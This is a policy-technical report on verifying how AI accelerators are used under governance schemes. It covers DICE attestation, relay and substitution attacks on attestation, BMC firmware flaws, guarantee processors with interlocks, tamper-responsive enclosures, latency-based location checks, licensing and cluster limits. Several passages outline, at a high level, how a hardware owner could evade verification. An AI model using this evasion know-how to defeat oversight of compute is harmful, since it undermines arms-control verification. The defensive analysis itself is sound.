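DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, is a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body. It suits small chips because it needs little hardware. The chip starts with a secret set at manufacture. Before running any firmware, it combines the secret with a hash of the first piece of firmware and passes on only the result. That piece of firmware does the same for the next:

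secret 1 = KDF(device secret, hash of firmware 1)

secret 2 = KDF(secret 1, hash of firmware 2)

A key derivation function (KDF) is a calculation that nobody can practically reverse. If the owner alters firmware 1, both results change, and so do the signing keys the chip derives from them. The altered firmware cannot sign as the approved version because it never receives that version's key.

NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors, uses DICE. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains that the company installs one certificate in write-protected memory during production. Each time the card starts, it generates further certificates in memory that loses its contents without power, and signs with the last certificate's key. The card also has its own BMC. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* lists separate roots of trust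 for the card's main processors and that BMC.

Most roots of trust are closed designs, so verifiers have to rely on each manufacturer's account of how they work. In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA introduced Caliptra, an open root of trust that any chipmaker can build into its processors. It uses DICE for identity. Outsiders can study the design, but they still need a way to confirm that a finished chip matches it.

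The Open Compute Project (OCP), through which companies share designs for data-centre hardware, publishes attestation guidelines and runs a firmware review programme called S.A.F.E. Under the programme, an approved outside company examines a manufacturer's firmware and issues a signed summary that includes the hash of the version it reviewed. A verifier can compare that hash with the measurement in a component's attestation to check that the component loaded the reviewed firmware.

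Adoption in 2026 is uneven. NVIDIA lists five products with attestation based on SPDM and OCP's guidelines: the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 network cards, BlueField-3, and the NVLink 6 switch chip, which is newer than the switches in the GB200. Most of the GB200 switch tray's roots of trust are in separate chips, whereas Caliptra would put one inside each part. NVIDIA's reference values follow a draft standard, and *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* warns that the format may change when the standard is final. In the abstract for a planned conference talk on extending attestation to whole racks, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) list inconsistent implementations and gaps in policy standards among the problems they had met.

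These standards do little to reduce reliance on NVIDIA. For its networking products, the company certifies that a part is genuine and supplies the reference values. Intel's service normally sends accelerator reports to NVIDIA for checking, and returns no result if NVIDIA's service is unavailable. Intel's local checker still gets its reference values from NVIDIA. A treaty body that distrusts NVIDIA would probably gain more from outside firmware reviews than from additional NVIDIA signatures.

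### Wiring and parts that cannot attest

An owner can change what a server does without changing any firmware. For example, new cables could join accelerators that a rule is supposed to keep apart, and the hash of the switch firmware would stay the same. The switch tray's software monitors the fabric for changes, so a scheme could require it to sign a map of the connections. The verifier would then have to trust that software while it runs, in addition to checking how it started.

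Accelerators could instead authenticate the device at the other end of each link and report the results themselves. This would also catch many wiring changes, and it would favour the accelerator-only approach because the verifier would no longer need the switch's map.

Small logic chips are harder to attest. NVIDIA's update instructions show that the GB200 switch tray has up to four CPLDs with updatable firmware, but none of them appears in the attestation table. According to NVIDIA's manual for the tray's BMC, every component except the CPLD reports a meaningful firmware version. For the DGX B200, NVIDIA's release notes, *Version 25.04.1*, list firmware for CPLDs, Broadcom PCIe switches and Astera Labs retimers, but list external roots of trust only for the BMC, the CPU's start-up firmware and the GPU tray. The other parts may still have identity keys, but these lists give a verifier no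 documented way to check them.

Weak attestation evidence may not matter much for a retimer, because encryption protects the data it carries and the worst it can do is interrupt the link. But a CPLD may control power and resets, which encryption doesn't protect. Some of the components that full attestation most needs to cover are therefore among those with the weakest evidence.

A nearby root of trust could measure a CPLD's firmware, much as one already does for the FPGA. The manufacturer could instead make the firmware permanent at the factory, but then nobody could repair a flaw in it. Component makers could add identity keys if someone paid them to. A scheme's designers could also accept the gap where an interruption helps the owner very little, as with a licence that the accelerator checks itself.

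### Whether the part is on the board

A valid signature shows that a genuine part answered, but not that the part sits on the board the verifier is asking about. Suppose an owner runs altered firmware on a switch in tray A and keeps an unmodified switch in tray B. When the verifier sends a random number to tray A, the owner forwards it to tray B and returns that switch's answer. The signature, the number and the measurement are all correct. The verifier can't detect the substitution from the reference values because they contain no serial numbers.

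The verifier could keep a register of which certificate belongs to which tray. If the switch in tray B then answered attestation requests for both trays, the verifier would see the same identity twice. The owner could still keep tray A's registered switch somewhere else, using it only to answer attestation requests, while an unregistered switch ran in tray A. But the owner would need a spare genuine switch for each altered one. With two switches per tray, altering 100 trays would take 200 spares. These would add to the owner's costs, though perhaps not by much compared with the price of the accelerators in those racks.

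External roots of trust further weaken the link between signature and part. The signing chip is separate from the processor it measures, so its signature is weaker evidence about the processor than one made inside the processor would be.

Nertney and Gilson's abstract includes this among the open problems, describing it as "binding discrete components into trusted subsystems" to prevent relay and substitution attacks. A relay attack forwards the question to another machine, as in the example, and a substitution attack swaps one part for another.

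One possible solution is for parts to authenticate each other over the connections they use for work. If an accelerator sent data only through a switch that had proved its identity on that link, a registered switch in another building would be useless unless the owner also relayed all the traffic there. NVLink is so fast that relaying its traffic over any distance would probably be impractical, but slower management connections lack this protection. An inspector could also install certificates that record which server each part belongs to, and BlueField-3 already has spare slots for customers' certificates. But a certificate would move with its part, so the scheme would still need inspections or seals to detect the move.

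### Flaws in approved firmware

Even when attestation confirms that the right part is on the right board, the part's approved firmware may have a security flaw. BMCs have a poor security record. NVIDIA's security researchers found a flaw in BMC firmware that could let an attacker take control without logging in. They also found a way to change a server's start-up settings and turn off secure boot. The firmware lacked several protections that are standard in modern software.

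In June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a login bypass flaw in BMC firmware from AMI, which supplies many server makers, to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. In September, the security company Binarly reported flaws in BMCs from the server maker Supermicro that allowed someone with administrator access to install altered firmware. In chip governance, the owner already has that access. Supermicro issued fixes.

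Attestation helps with known flaws. A verifier can check which firmware version a BMC has loaded and reject any version older than the fix. It may also detect altered firmware that the BMC's own update check wrongly accepted, because the external root of trust measures the flash separately. On the GB200 switch tray, the TPM register for secure boot policy should also show if someone has turned secure boot off.

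Attestation helps much less with flaws the verifier doesn't know about. A measurement describes the firmware in storage or the code loaded at start-up. If an owner exploits a flaw while the BMC is running, the stored firmware may stay the same, and the next attestation will still match the reference value. Restarting the BMC before each check would clear some of these attacks, but the owner could repeat them afterwards.

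AI is making such flaws easier to find. Attackers exploit only a small share of public flaws, but that is less reassuring when the adversary owns the server, because the owner can choose which flaw to use and has years to look for it.

Finding more flaws should eventually make firmware safer, but only on machines that receive the fixes. In the meantime, it increases the risk of relying on many parts. If AI tools doubled each part's chance of an exploitable flaw from 2% to 4% in the earlier ten-part illustration, the chance of at least one part having such a flaw would rise from 18% to about 34%.

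## The case for a separate checking processor in a sealed enclosure

An accelerator-only scheme relies on the security features of one very complicated chip, while a scheme that attests every component relies on similar features in dozens of parts. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security built into AI chips and other high-performance chips in the same cluster, especially CPUs, is strong enough for rival states to depend on. Their evidence comes from published research and 18 interviews with experts in fields such as hardware, computer security and AI policy.

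### Six obstacles to trusting AI chips

Two of the obstacles they list reflect how companies have built chips so far:

- Mixed track record: researchers with small budgets have defeated the security features of several leading companies. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel trusted platform module that had a high security certification. Some products have improved, and publicly known methods of bypassing secure boot on iPhones now work only on phones with very old software.
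- Weak security practices: interviewees said that hardware companies rarely ask leading security laboratories to attack their products. In six interviews, experts favoured hardware security modules, which are parts of a chip that do nothing but security.

The other four would remain even if companies took more care:

- Performance: security can slow a chip down or delay its release. One expert said it was "very difficult" to persuade hardware companies to accept this.
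- Suppliers: the verifier may distrust the companies that design and make the chip, particularly in an agreement between the United States and China.
- Surroundings: the chip runs in a building and on a network that the owner controls.
- Repairs: nobody can usually fix a hardware flaw after manufacture. At $30,000 each, replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

Baker and colleagues say that leading AI chips lack hardware security modules, and that NVIDIA uses its broader-purpose GSP instead. This account seems incomplete, since Gu and colleagues found a separate Foundation Security Processor on the H100. Dedicated security hardware also has a poor record. One interviewee said that researchers had broken every hardware security module they had obtained.

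Moving the check to a separate chip removes some of the obstacles to securing it, but doesn't by itself make it secure. The chip could have a simple, open design and come from suppliers the verifier accepts. Its makers could put security ahead of speed, and replacing a flawed one wouldn't mean replacing the accelerator. Baker and colleagues expect on-chip mechanisms to have irreparable flaws without a major effort to prevent them, and suggest separating AI hardware from verification hardware as an alternative. They accept that existing chips may be secure enough, and still include on-chip checks as one of six layers of verification.

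### What an outside check must infer

The main reply to this argument is that a check inside the chip can read the code and data directly, while a device outside can only be used to infer what the chip is doing from other evidence, such as power use. Baker and colleagues accept that this leaves room for error and evasion. If a verifier could account for a cluster's computation only to within 5%, for example, the owner of 100,000 accelerators could hide a job that used 5,000 of them.

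Network taps, which copy the data that chips exchange, give more detail than power meters. But MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) points out that taps must intercept all or almost all communication to be effective. Some of it runs over proprietary links that are hard to tap without redesigning the hardware.

Taps also conflict with the accelerator-only approach. If accelerators encrypt everything that leaves the package, a tap collects only ciphertext, which the verifier can't read without the keys. One solution is to put the checking device where the data is still unencrypted and have it do the encrypting.

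### The guarantee processor and the interlock

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes such a device, a guarantee processor that would sit between the accelerator and the rest of the world. It could report only the conclusion of its checks, such as that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train. Its rules could also let it block the accelerator.

Petrie and Aarne work out the technical details. A guarantee processor doesn't have to run AI models quickly, so it can be much smaller and simpler than an accelerator. Its designers could publish the design, and auditors could compare it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. Three processors from different manufacturers could run the same check and act on the majority result. The processor could accept an update only if a set number of parties had signed it, to stop one government from rewriting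 the rules.

In the version Petrie and Aarne consider most robust, the guarantee processor controls an interlock, a component on the only path for data and instructions into or out of the accelerator. The verifier then has less need to understand or trust what happens inside the accelerator.

Suppose a rule limits how many arithmetic operations may go into one model. Accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to accelerator B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each interlock kept a single total, B would report 3,000 and A would add this to its own 2,000, giving 5,000, although the accelerators performed only 3,000 operations.

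To avoid this, each interlock keeps a log with a separate count for every accelerator that contributed to its data, and sends the whole log with anything it transmits. For each accelerator, the receiving interlock keeps the higher of its own count and the one it received. When B's result comes back to A, A's log shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A log covering a million accelerators would take about 30 megabytes.

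An owner could try to cheat by bringing in the results of an earlier run disguised as ordinary training data. The interlock could require an auditor's approval for large amounts of outside data, or delay it for months. Petrie and Aarne estimate that with a three-month delay, a run ten times over the limit would take at least 30 months.

However, the interlock can't treat the accelerator entirely as a black box. It monitors what enters and leaves, but it also needs a count of the operations the accelerator performed in between. It could read the accelerator's performance counters, which would mean trusting the accelerator again, or make a rougher estimate from power use.

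The guarantee processor could also repeat some of the calculations itself. Petrie and Aarne would like it to have about 1/192 of a Blackwell chip's computing power, enough to repeat roughly 0.5% of the work. If it selected calculations at random, an owner who falsified 1,000 of them would have less than a 1% chance of escaping every check. This assumes that the processor receives the true inputs and results, which depends on where it is installed.

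### Where the processor could sit

| Location | What it could see | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator die | The chip's internal state and memory | Needs the chip designer's help, and outsiders may struggle to audit it |
| High-bandwidth memory | Model weights and other working data | Current memory has little or no programmable processing |
| Network card | Traffic to other servers, and possibly accelerator memory | Misses traffic that stays on the GPU fabric |
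| Management module | Power use and board status, and possibly accelerator memory | Lies off the main data path, so its readings are easier to falsify |

On some newer servers, the BMC sits on a plug-in management module. A verifier could fairly easily replace that module with the checker, which would also remove one of the board's most worrying parts. But the new module would have no interlock, because the accelerator's data doesn't pass through it.

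Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising option for outside developers. Data-centre operators can already substitute cards from another manufacturer, as Amazon does in its NVIDIA racks. Modern cards also have processors and encryption hardware.

A network card has less data to check than the other parts on the data path, but more traffic bypasses it. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes per second with its memory and 900 over NVLink, while its PCIe route to the wider network carries 128. All the accelerators in a 72-accelerator rack could exchange data over NVLink without any of it passing through a network card. The card could read the accelerators' memory over PCIe to compensate, but a sophisticated owner might falsify what it reads. NVIDIA's confidential mode also blocked third-party devices from reading that memory when Petrie and Aarne wrote.

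A guarantee processor on the accelerator die would be best placed to observe the accelerator and hardest to tamper with. But it would also share the accelerator's designer, factory and release schedule, which would reintroduce several of the obstacles Baker and colleagues describe.

### Where to draw the wall

A secure enclosure can surround a single chip, a circuit board, a tray or a whole rack. It protects everything inside from physical tampering, so only traffic that enters or leaves it needs encryption. If the enclosure surrounds a single chip, traffic on the GPU fabric must be encrypted. A rack-sized enclosure contains the fabric's cables and switches, along with the CPUs and BMCs.

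A rack-sized enclosure would also help with parts that can't attest, because an owner couldn't swap a switch or add a cable without breaching the wall. But the wall wouldn't block commands that arrive through a legitimate connection. The BMC in a sealed rack would still accept instructions from the management network, so it would stay in the trusted computing base unless the guarantee processor also controlled that connection.

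Large enclosures are probably quicker to design and install because they can follow standard tray and rack dimensions, but they are harder to keep closed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) uses data from Meta's training of Llama 3 to estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 accelerator-hours. At that rate, a single accelerator would fail about once every six years, a tray of four would have a failure about every 17 months, and a rack of 72 would have one about every 29 days. A restart fixes some failures, but others need a technician, and each visit gives the owner a chance to disguise tampering as a repair.

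Manufacturers could include spare accelerators so that a rack keeps working after several fail. Petrie and Aarne think this would suit NVIDIA's racks, where every accelerator connects through central switches. It would be harder with Google's TPUs, which connect in a grid, because one failed chip disrupts the routes around it.

Cooling is another constraint, since each B200 can give off up to 1,200 watts. If the enclosure wall runs between the chip and its cooling plate, it must be very thin and conduct heat well. A wall farther out needs openings for air or liquid. Air could pass through a metal foam that blocks any straight path for a tool, and sensors could detect changes in the foam's shape. Liquid could circulate entirely inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall.

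A larger enclosure also has more surface where an attacker might find a weak point, and a single breach exposes every accelerator inside. Breaching a small enclosure exposes fewer accelerators, and attacking logic protected at the scale of a chip would probably take advanced laboratory equipment. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining chip-scale protection with an outer enclosure that makes it harder to bring such equipment near the chip.

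Cankaya and colleagues draw the boundary around an entire data centre. Devices on every external cable would remove places to hide messages, such as unused fields in network traffic, and send the verifier a hash of each batch of data. The owner would keep the original data and produce it if challenged. The two sides would check each other's devices through optical splitters, which copy the light in a fibre without letting the observer change it.

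This design doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. That matters because Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which found that no single technique gives enough assurance about a chip's integrity against a highly capable adversary. But their gateway can't monitor what happens inside the building, so an owner could run a forbidden computation and hide the results in ordinary chatbot answers. They estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 accelerators could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They propose to close most of this gap by making AI outputs exactly reproducible. The gateway also requires physical monitoring to ensure that no other connection leaves the building.

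### Tamper evidence and tamper response

How strong the enclosure must be depends on whether the owner fears detection. A company that breaks domestic rules usually needs to hide it, as Volkswagen did when it cheated on emissions tests. Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure, which only has to show inspectors signs of tampering, sufficient for such an owner. It could use seals and cameras like those that monitor nuclear material. Some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but secretly defeating the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators would be much harder than defeating a few.

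Tamper evidence can't restrain a state that has decided to abandon a treaty openly. Inspectors would find the broken seals, but the state would still have working accelerators and could use them without restriction. A guarantee about future use therefore requires a tamper response, which disables the accelerator before anyone can bypass the checks.

One common design runs a fine conductive mesh through the enclosure wall. Cutting the mesh changes its electrical properties, which sensors detect, and a battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off. After detecting a breach, the system could erase the secret keys so that the accelerator could no longer sign claims. The system could also stop the accelerator from computing by permanently altering thousands of tiny fuses in the chip or damaging the chip with a voltage surge. Erasing the accelerator's firmware might not be enough, because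 an owner who obtained one copy of the firmware could restore it on every chip.

An automatic tamper response is risky for honest owners because a false alarm could destroy expensive hardware, and an enemy might try to trigger one deliberately. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes keeping the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set it off remotely.

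Existing products offer some precedent. HashiCorp's *Private Machines* describes the ENFORCER SRX1 as the first cloud-ready server certified to Level 4 of FIPS 140-2, the highest level of a US standard for cryptographic hardware. Petrie and Aarne knew of no public break of the current Level 4 devices, although researchers had broken an older IBM one. They still expect that states could defeat the best enclosures available, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. That cost would deter an owner who must defeat thousands of enclosures more than it would a thief who needs to open only one to get a model's weights.

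The researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple's original idea for flexible guarantees would have made inspections unnecessary. Each device would enforce agreed rules by itself, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. Dalrymple and his co-authors later concluded that the software and enclosure in early versions wouldn't be trustworthy enough for this, and that occasional inspections would probably be necessary. Inspectors need an inventory of the devices' owners and locations, so this approach depends on one as well.

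### How soon it could be ready

Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build the checking hardware into all leading accelerators. Older chips would then remain useful for training the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If work began at the end of 2026, the new hardware would displace the old 3.7 to 7.9 years later, between about September 2030 and late 2034.

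Adding parts to existing servers could be faster. Petrie and Aarne think an outside project with a budget of $10 million to $100 million could deploy the parts in two to four years if they proved easy to integrate. The project would use a tamper-evident enclosure and a network card as the interlock. The verifier would also have to make sure owners didn't divert accelerators before the new parts went in.

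Prototypes so far cover only parts of the design. One early guarantee processor relies on high-resolution power measurements. BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) tested explosives as a tamper response on an older NVIDIA data-centre GPU. Four of eight tests destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had no clear effect. The project left integration with tamper sensors for later. Any product would also need safe containment and permits.

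Other groups are working on the enclosure. On the forum LessWrong, jonathan h describes TamperSec, a company that develops enclosures for AI hardware and was recruiting engineers to design prototypes. A team listed in the PL Network directory reports demonstrating prototypes of open, tamper-proof computing hardware at the AI Security Forum. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built their gateway, but they expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

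Demand may also come from AI companies that want to protect their models from theft. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) tells buyers to include tamper protection in their contracts for accelerators, and to agree on security features with chipmakers before the design goes to the factory. For systems that hold the most sensitive models, it also requires racks that block electromagnetic signals. A verifier would still need its own assurance that the owner hadn't disabled these measures.

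## Which governance tasks the accelerator can perform alone

Suppose an accelerator's own security works, so the owner can't extract its key, alter its firmware or interfere with its circuits, but every other part of the server may be compromised. Some governance tasks would still succeed and others would fail, so how much of the server a scheme must trust depends on the task.

### Location

A location check times a message. The verifier sets up landmarks, which are servers in known places with reliable clocks. A landmark in Singapore sends an accelerator a fresh random number and measures how long the signed number takes to come back. Suppose it takes 10 milliseconds. The signal had to cover the distance twice, so:

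maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond, so if the signal takes at most 5 ms each way, the accelerator must be within 1,500 km of the landmark in Singapore. Light travels at about two-thirds of that speed through optical fibre, which reduces the limit to 1,000 km. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so an accelerator there could not have sent the reply in that time.

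The network cards, CPU and PCIe parts on the route can't sign for the accelerator or prepare a reply early, so they can only make the accelerator look farther away, by delaying the message. If they add 4 milliseconds, the speed-of-light limit on its distance grows from 1,500 km to 2,100 km.

Only the 1,500 km figure is a physical limit, since a radio or satellite link can be faster than fibre. Many proposals also use tighter estimates based on how fast internet traffic normally travels. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal published in 2024 by the think tank IAPS, warns that an owner could use dark fibre, meaning a private cable free of congestion and detours, to reply faster than the verifier expects. If ordinary traffic in a region covers 600 km and back in 10 milliseconds, a chip on a direct private cable could be up to 1,000 km away and still pass as being within 600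 km. O'Gara and colleagues suggest taking many measurements from many landmarks, which makes it harder to fake a consistent location.

A later, undated design document with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes how the calibration could work. Landmarks time messages to one another over known distances. Each landmark then contacts the chip about 20 times and uses the fastest reply, which was delayed least by congestion. The document cites research that was accurate to about 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, and similarly accurate in the United States with 450.

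That is enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but not to tell which side of every border a chip is on. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest point, so a landmark on Taiwan's main island would need a reply within about 0.9 milliseconds to rule out mainland China by the speed of light alone. That limit includes the time the accelerator takes to sign. The design document suggests more landmarks or authenticated satellite signals for such places.

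The CPU needs particular care because most accelerators can't run the network protocol themselves. The document has the CPU run it for them, but specifies that the CPU should only relay signed messages and never be able to create them. Otherwise a CPU in Singapore could answer for an accelerator in Shenzhen. The accelerator's key must also be used in every reply the landmark times. If the accelerator signs only once, at the start of a session, and the CPU answers the timed messages, the check locates the CPU instead of the accelerator.

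With that condition met, the accelerator can show that it is near a landmark without help from any other trusted part of the server. But it can't show where it is if the owner disconnects it. O'Gara and colleagues say that regulators could assume the worst about a slow reply, and the same rule could cover a missing reply if the verifier has a register of where each chip should be. Even then, a reply may be missing for innocent reasons. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that timing checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

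*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged this method and its alternatives on whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the report, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only timing checks and physical inspections met all four criteria. Video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory software, satellite positioning and methods based on network addresses fell short on security. IAPS found in 2024 that someone could fake a GPS signal with about $200 of equipment.

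CSET also compared costs in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks. CSET still wants inspections to follow up on leads from the timing checks. Those leads could be useful to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls and is severely short of resources, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

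CSET is less optimistic about the overall value. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and says the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends letting companies try different methods before the bureau mandates any. It also says that one body should be responsible for knowing where each chip belongs, even after several sales, and that a certified third party should run the landmarks. These requirements concern institutions outside the server, so attesting more of the board would do little to meet them.

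All of these tasks still depend on the accelerator's key staying secret. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying a chip by its physical characteristics in case its owner extracts the key. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests.

### Licensing

Licensing suits the accelerator better because the accelerator enforces the rule itself. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal design that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. Each licence is a small file, signed by a regulator, that contains a licence number, the identity of one accelerator and an allowance of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work).

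Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last 7.7 days of continuous use at 1.5 billion cycles per second. The accelerator accepts the licence only if the signature is valid, the identity matches and the licence number is higher than any it has used before. It then records the number, adds the cycles to its allowance and counts down as it runs. When the allowance reaches zero, it stops and looks for another licence.

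The accelerator can do this in a dishonest server only if it holds the necessary information itself.

| What the check needs | What the owner could do if another part supplied it |
|---|---|
| Regulator's public key | Substitute a different key and sign new licences |
| Accelerator's identity | Use one licence on thousands of accelerators |
| Usage counter | Report less use than took place |
| Record of used licences | Restore an old record and use a licence again |
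| Oldest permitted firmware version | Return to firmware that has no licence check |
| Today's date, if licences expire by date | Set the date back |

Storage is the hardest of these to provide. The accelerator needs a record of used licences that can't be rolled back. Signing the record wouldn't be enough, because someone could restore last month's copy, which also has a valid signature. Petrie suggests using the chip's eFuses, which can't be reset after use, but estimates that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used one fuse and 100 were free, licences would have to last about 18 days each to cover a five-year working life. With 20 free, they would have to last three months, and in an emergency a regulator might have to wait that long for the chips to stop.

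An accelerator without protected storage could instead request permission every time it starts. It would send the regulator a fresh random number and begin work only after the regulator signed and returned it, so it wouldn't need to keep a record of past licences. But a data centre would have to reach the regulator after every restart.

Petrie's main design also avoids storing the remaining allowance, so if the accelerator loses power, the owner loses whatever was left on the licence. This is inconvenient after a power cut, but it removes one reason the scheme would need to trust the BMC. A BMC that keeps restarting an accelerator uses up the owner's licences and gains no extra computation.

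If licences expire by date and the CPU supplies the date, the CPU joins the trusted computing base. A signed date from the regulator would prevent forgery, but the owner could still benefit from delaying it, because an accelerator that received Monday's date on Thursday would accept a licence that expired on Tuesday. The accelerator could detect such a delay by including a random number in its request and timing the answer with its own counter. If a signed answer containing that number arrived within two seconds, the date would be at most two seconds old.

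Counting cycles is simpler. If the owner slows the clock that drives the computation, the count and the work done fall together. But the count must come from that same clock, and someone might tamper with the counter's wiring. Petrie suggests comparing several readings and cancelling the remaining allowance if they disagree. Existing performance counters may not be good enough for this. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for metering but the weakest against an adversary, because their designers built them for debugging and left them accessible through firmware.

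It's also unclear whether today's hardware keeps all of this inside the accelerator package. Petrie concludes from NVIDIA's documentation that the H100 has the most important features, including protection against a return to old firmware. But according to the documentation, that protection comes from a CEC device, a separate security controller that checks the firmware before the accelerator starts. A licence scheme that relied on this controller would have to trust both it and the accelerator, unless the protection were moved into the package.

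Petrie estimated that a robust firmware version would take about six months to develop. Apart from the accelerator, it would rely on the regulator and the manufacturer keeping their signing keys secret, since a leak of either key could undo the scheme. Requiring several regulators to sign each licence would reduce the risk from a leaked regulator key.

### Cluster limits

Accelerators must cooperate to enforce a limit on cluster size. An accelerator with one cable to a switch can't detect whether the switch connects it to eight other accelerators or eight thousand, so it has to authenticate each one it exchanges data with.

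Counting each accelerator's authenticated neighbours isn't enough either. O'Gara and colleagues describe an adjustable cap on how many others each accelerator may communicate with. With a cap of two, a thousand accelerators could still form a ring and pass data all the way round, as training software often does to combine results. The limit therefore has to apply to the group. O'Gara and colleagues also describe a "fixed set", in which each accelerator communicates at high speed only with members of one predefined group. Alternatively, the authority that approves the accelerators' encryption keys could check the whole layout before approving them.

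Switches could enforce the limit instead, but a switch or network card has information only about the devices directly connected to it, as O'Gara and colleagues point out. Cluster management software has information about more of the cluster, but the owner runs it. A scheme based on attested switches would have to combine many local reports, and would still have the gaps around routing settings and cabling. Encrypting the links between accelerators avoids these problems, so it seems clearly better for this task, except where a switch has to compute on the data.

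Even with encryption, data can leave a group through the CPU, because an accelerator has to send readable results to its CPU, which could pass them to a CPU in another group. The accelerator can't control what its CPU does with the data, but it can limit how much data crosses its own PCIe port. Suppose two groups are training copies of a model with 100 billion parameters and need to exchange an update of two bytes per parameter, or 200 gigabytes. The exchange would take about a fifth of a second at the 900 gigabytes per second of an H100's NVLink connections, but 200 seconds at one gigabyte per second, the cap in one proposal.

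Newer training methods exchange updates less often, which weakens any such cap. O'Gara and colleagues see this as a growing problem for cluster limits, and trusting more parts of the server wouldn't solve it.

The accelerators also have to trust one another. An owner who defeats licensing on one accelerator gets one unlicensed accelerator, but a few defeated accelerators could let many chips evade a cluster limit by acting as bridges that carry combined updates between groups.

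### Claims about workloads

An accelerator can measure its own work, but in a large training run it handles only a fragment of the job. In a small run on 16 accelerators, for example, the developer might split the model into four stages and train four copies of it, each on a quarter of the data. In each copy, the first stage receives the training text and the last stage receives the text the model should predict. The two middle stages receive only numbers from their neighbours. Eight of the accelerators therefore handle no text, and none of the 16 holds the whole model or dataset.

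The verifier has to combine the accelerators' records. It could calculate how much computation the run used by adding up 16 signed counts, without trusting the CPU. But if the owner submits only 12, the total will be too low even though every signature is valid. O'Gara and colleagues warn about such selective reporting. To solve this, each accelerator can record the authenticated peers with which it exchanged data, and the verifier can follow these links until it has a record from every accelerator named. Workload claims therefore depend on the same authenticated connections as cluster limits.

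Missing records matter less when a developer wants to show that a run used at least a certain amount of computation, perhaps for a promised safety test, than when the developer has to stay below a limit. Hiding computation helps only in the second case.

Claims about data involve the CPU, which reads the files, converts text into numbers and chooses the order. An accelerator can hash each batch it receives. If the developer later gives an auditor the original files and the conversion program, the auditor can repeat the conversion and compare the hashes. This comparison would reveal whether the CPU had substituted other data, so the scheme doesn't have to trust the CPU.

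A governance scheme must trust the CPU when no outside party will repeat the CPU's work. For example, a developer might refuse to show an auditor its dataset but let an approved program search it for weapons research. If that program runs on the CPU, the verifier needs evidence that the program ran unaltered on the same data that reached the accelerators. Petrie and Aarne describe software on attested CPUs as the most straightforward option for outside developers, and name two companies working on training records of this kind, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab.

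Accelerators alone are also enough for some safety tests but not others. For a test made up of written questions, the accelerators could sign hashes of the questions and answers, and the verifier could grade the answers itself. If a test requires a model to write and run programs, those programs usually run on a CPU. The accelerators can record the code the model wrote and the result the CPU returned, but they can't verify that the result came from running that code.

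Some questions, such as whether a chip is training AI, remain hard to answer however many components a scheme trusts. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using measurements such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested them against owners who disguise their work, for example by adding irrelevant computation. A trusted meter would not prevent this, because it would accurately measure the disguised activity.

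### Forging evidence and withholding it

A scheme has to trust any part of a server that could make a false claim pass as true. If a part can only delay or block messages, whether the scheme has to trust it depends on who is harmed. If only the owner is harmed, for example because a licence lapses, the scheme doesn't have to trust the part. If blocking messages helps the owner, for example by leaving chips out of an inventory, the scheme can avoid trusting the part only if it penalises missing messages heavily enough.

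The table applies these tests on the assumption that disturbances to an accelerator's power or clock can't defeat its internal checks. If they can, the power and clock supplies belong in the first column for every task that relies on the accelerator.

| Task | Must be trusted | Can only delay or deny | Does not matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that an accelerator is near a landmark | The accelerator; the landmarks | CPU, network cards, PCIe parts, BMC | GPU fabric |
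| Find missing accelerators | The accelerators; the register of chips | CPU, network cards, PCIe parts, BMC; the rules must penalise silence | GPU fabric |
| License by clock cycles | The accelerator, with its protected storage; the signing keys | CPU, network cards, PCIe parts, BMC | GPU fabric; the server's own clock |
| License by a date from the CPU | The accelerator; the signing keys; the CPU | Network cards, PCIe parts, BMC | GPU fabric |
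| Limit clusters with encrypted links | Every accelerator in the group; whoever approves the group; any switch that computes on data | Other switches, network cards, CPU, BMC | Cable layout |
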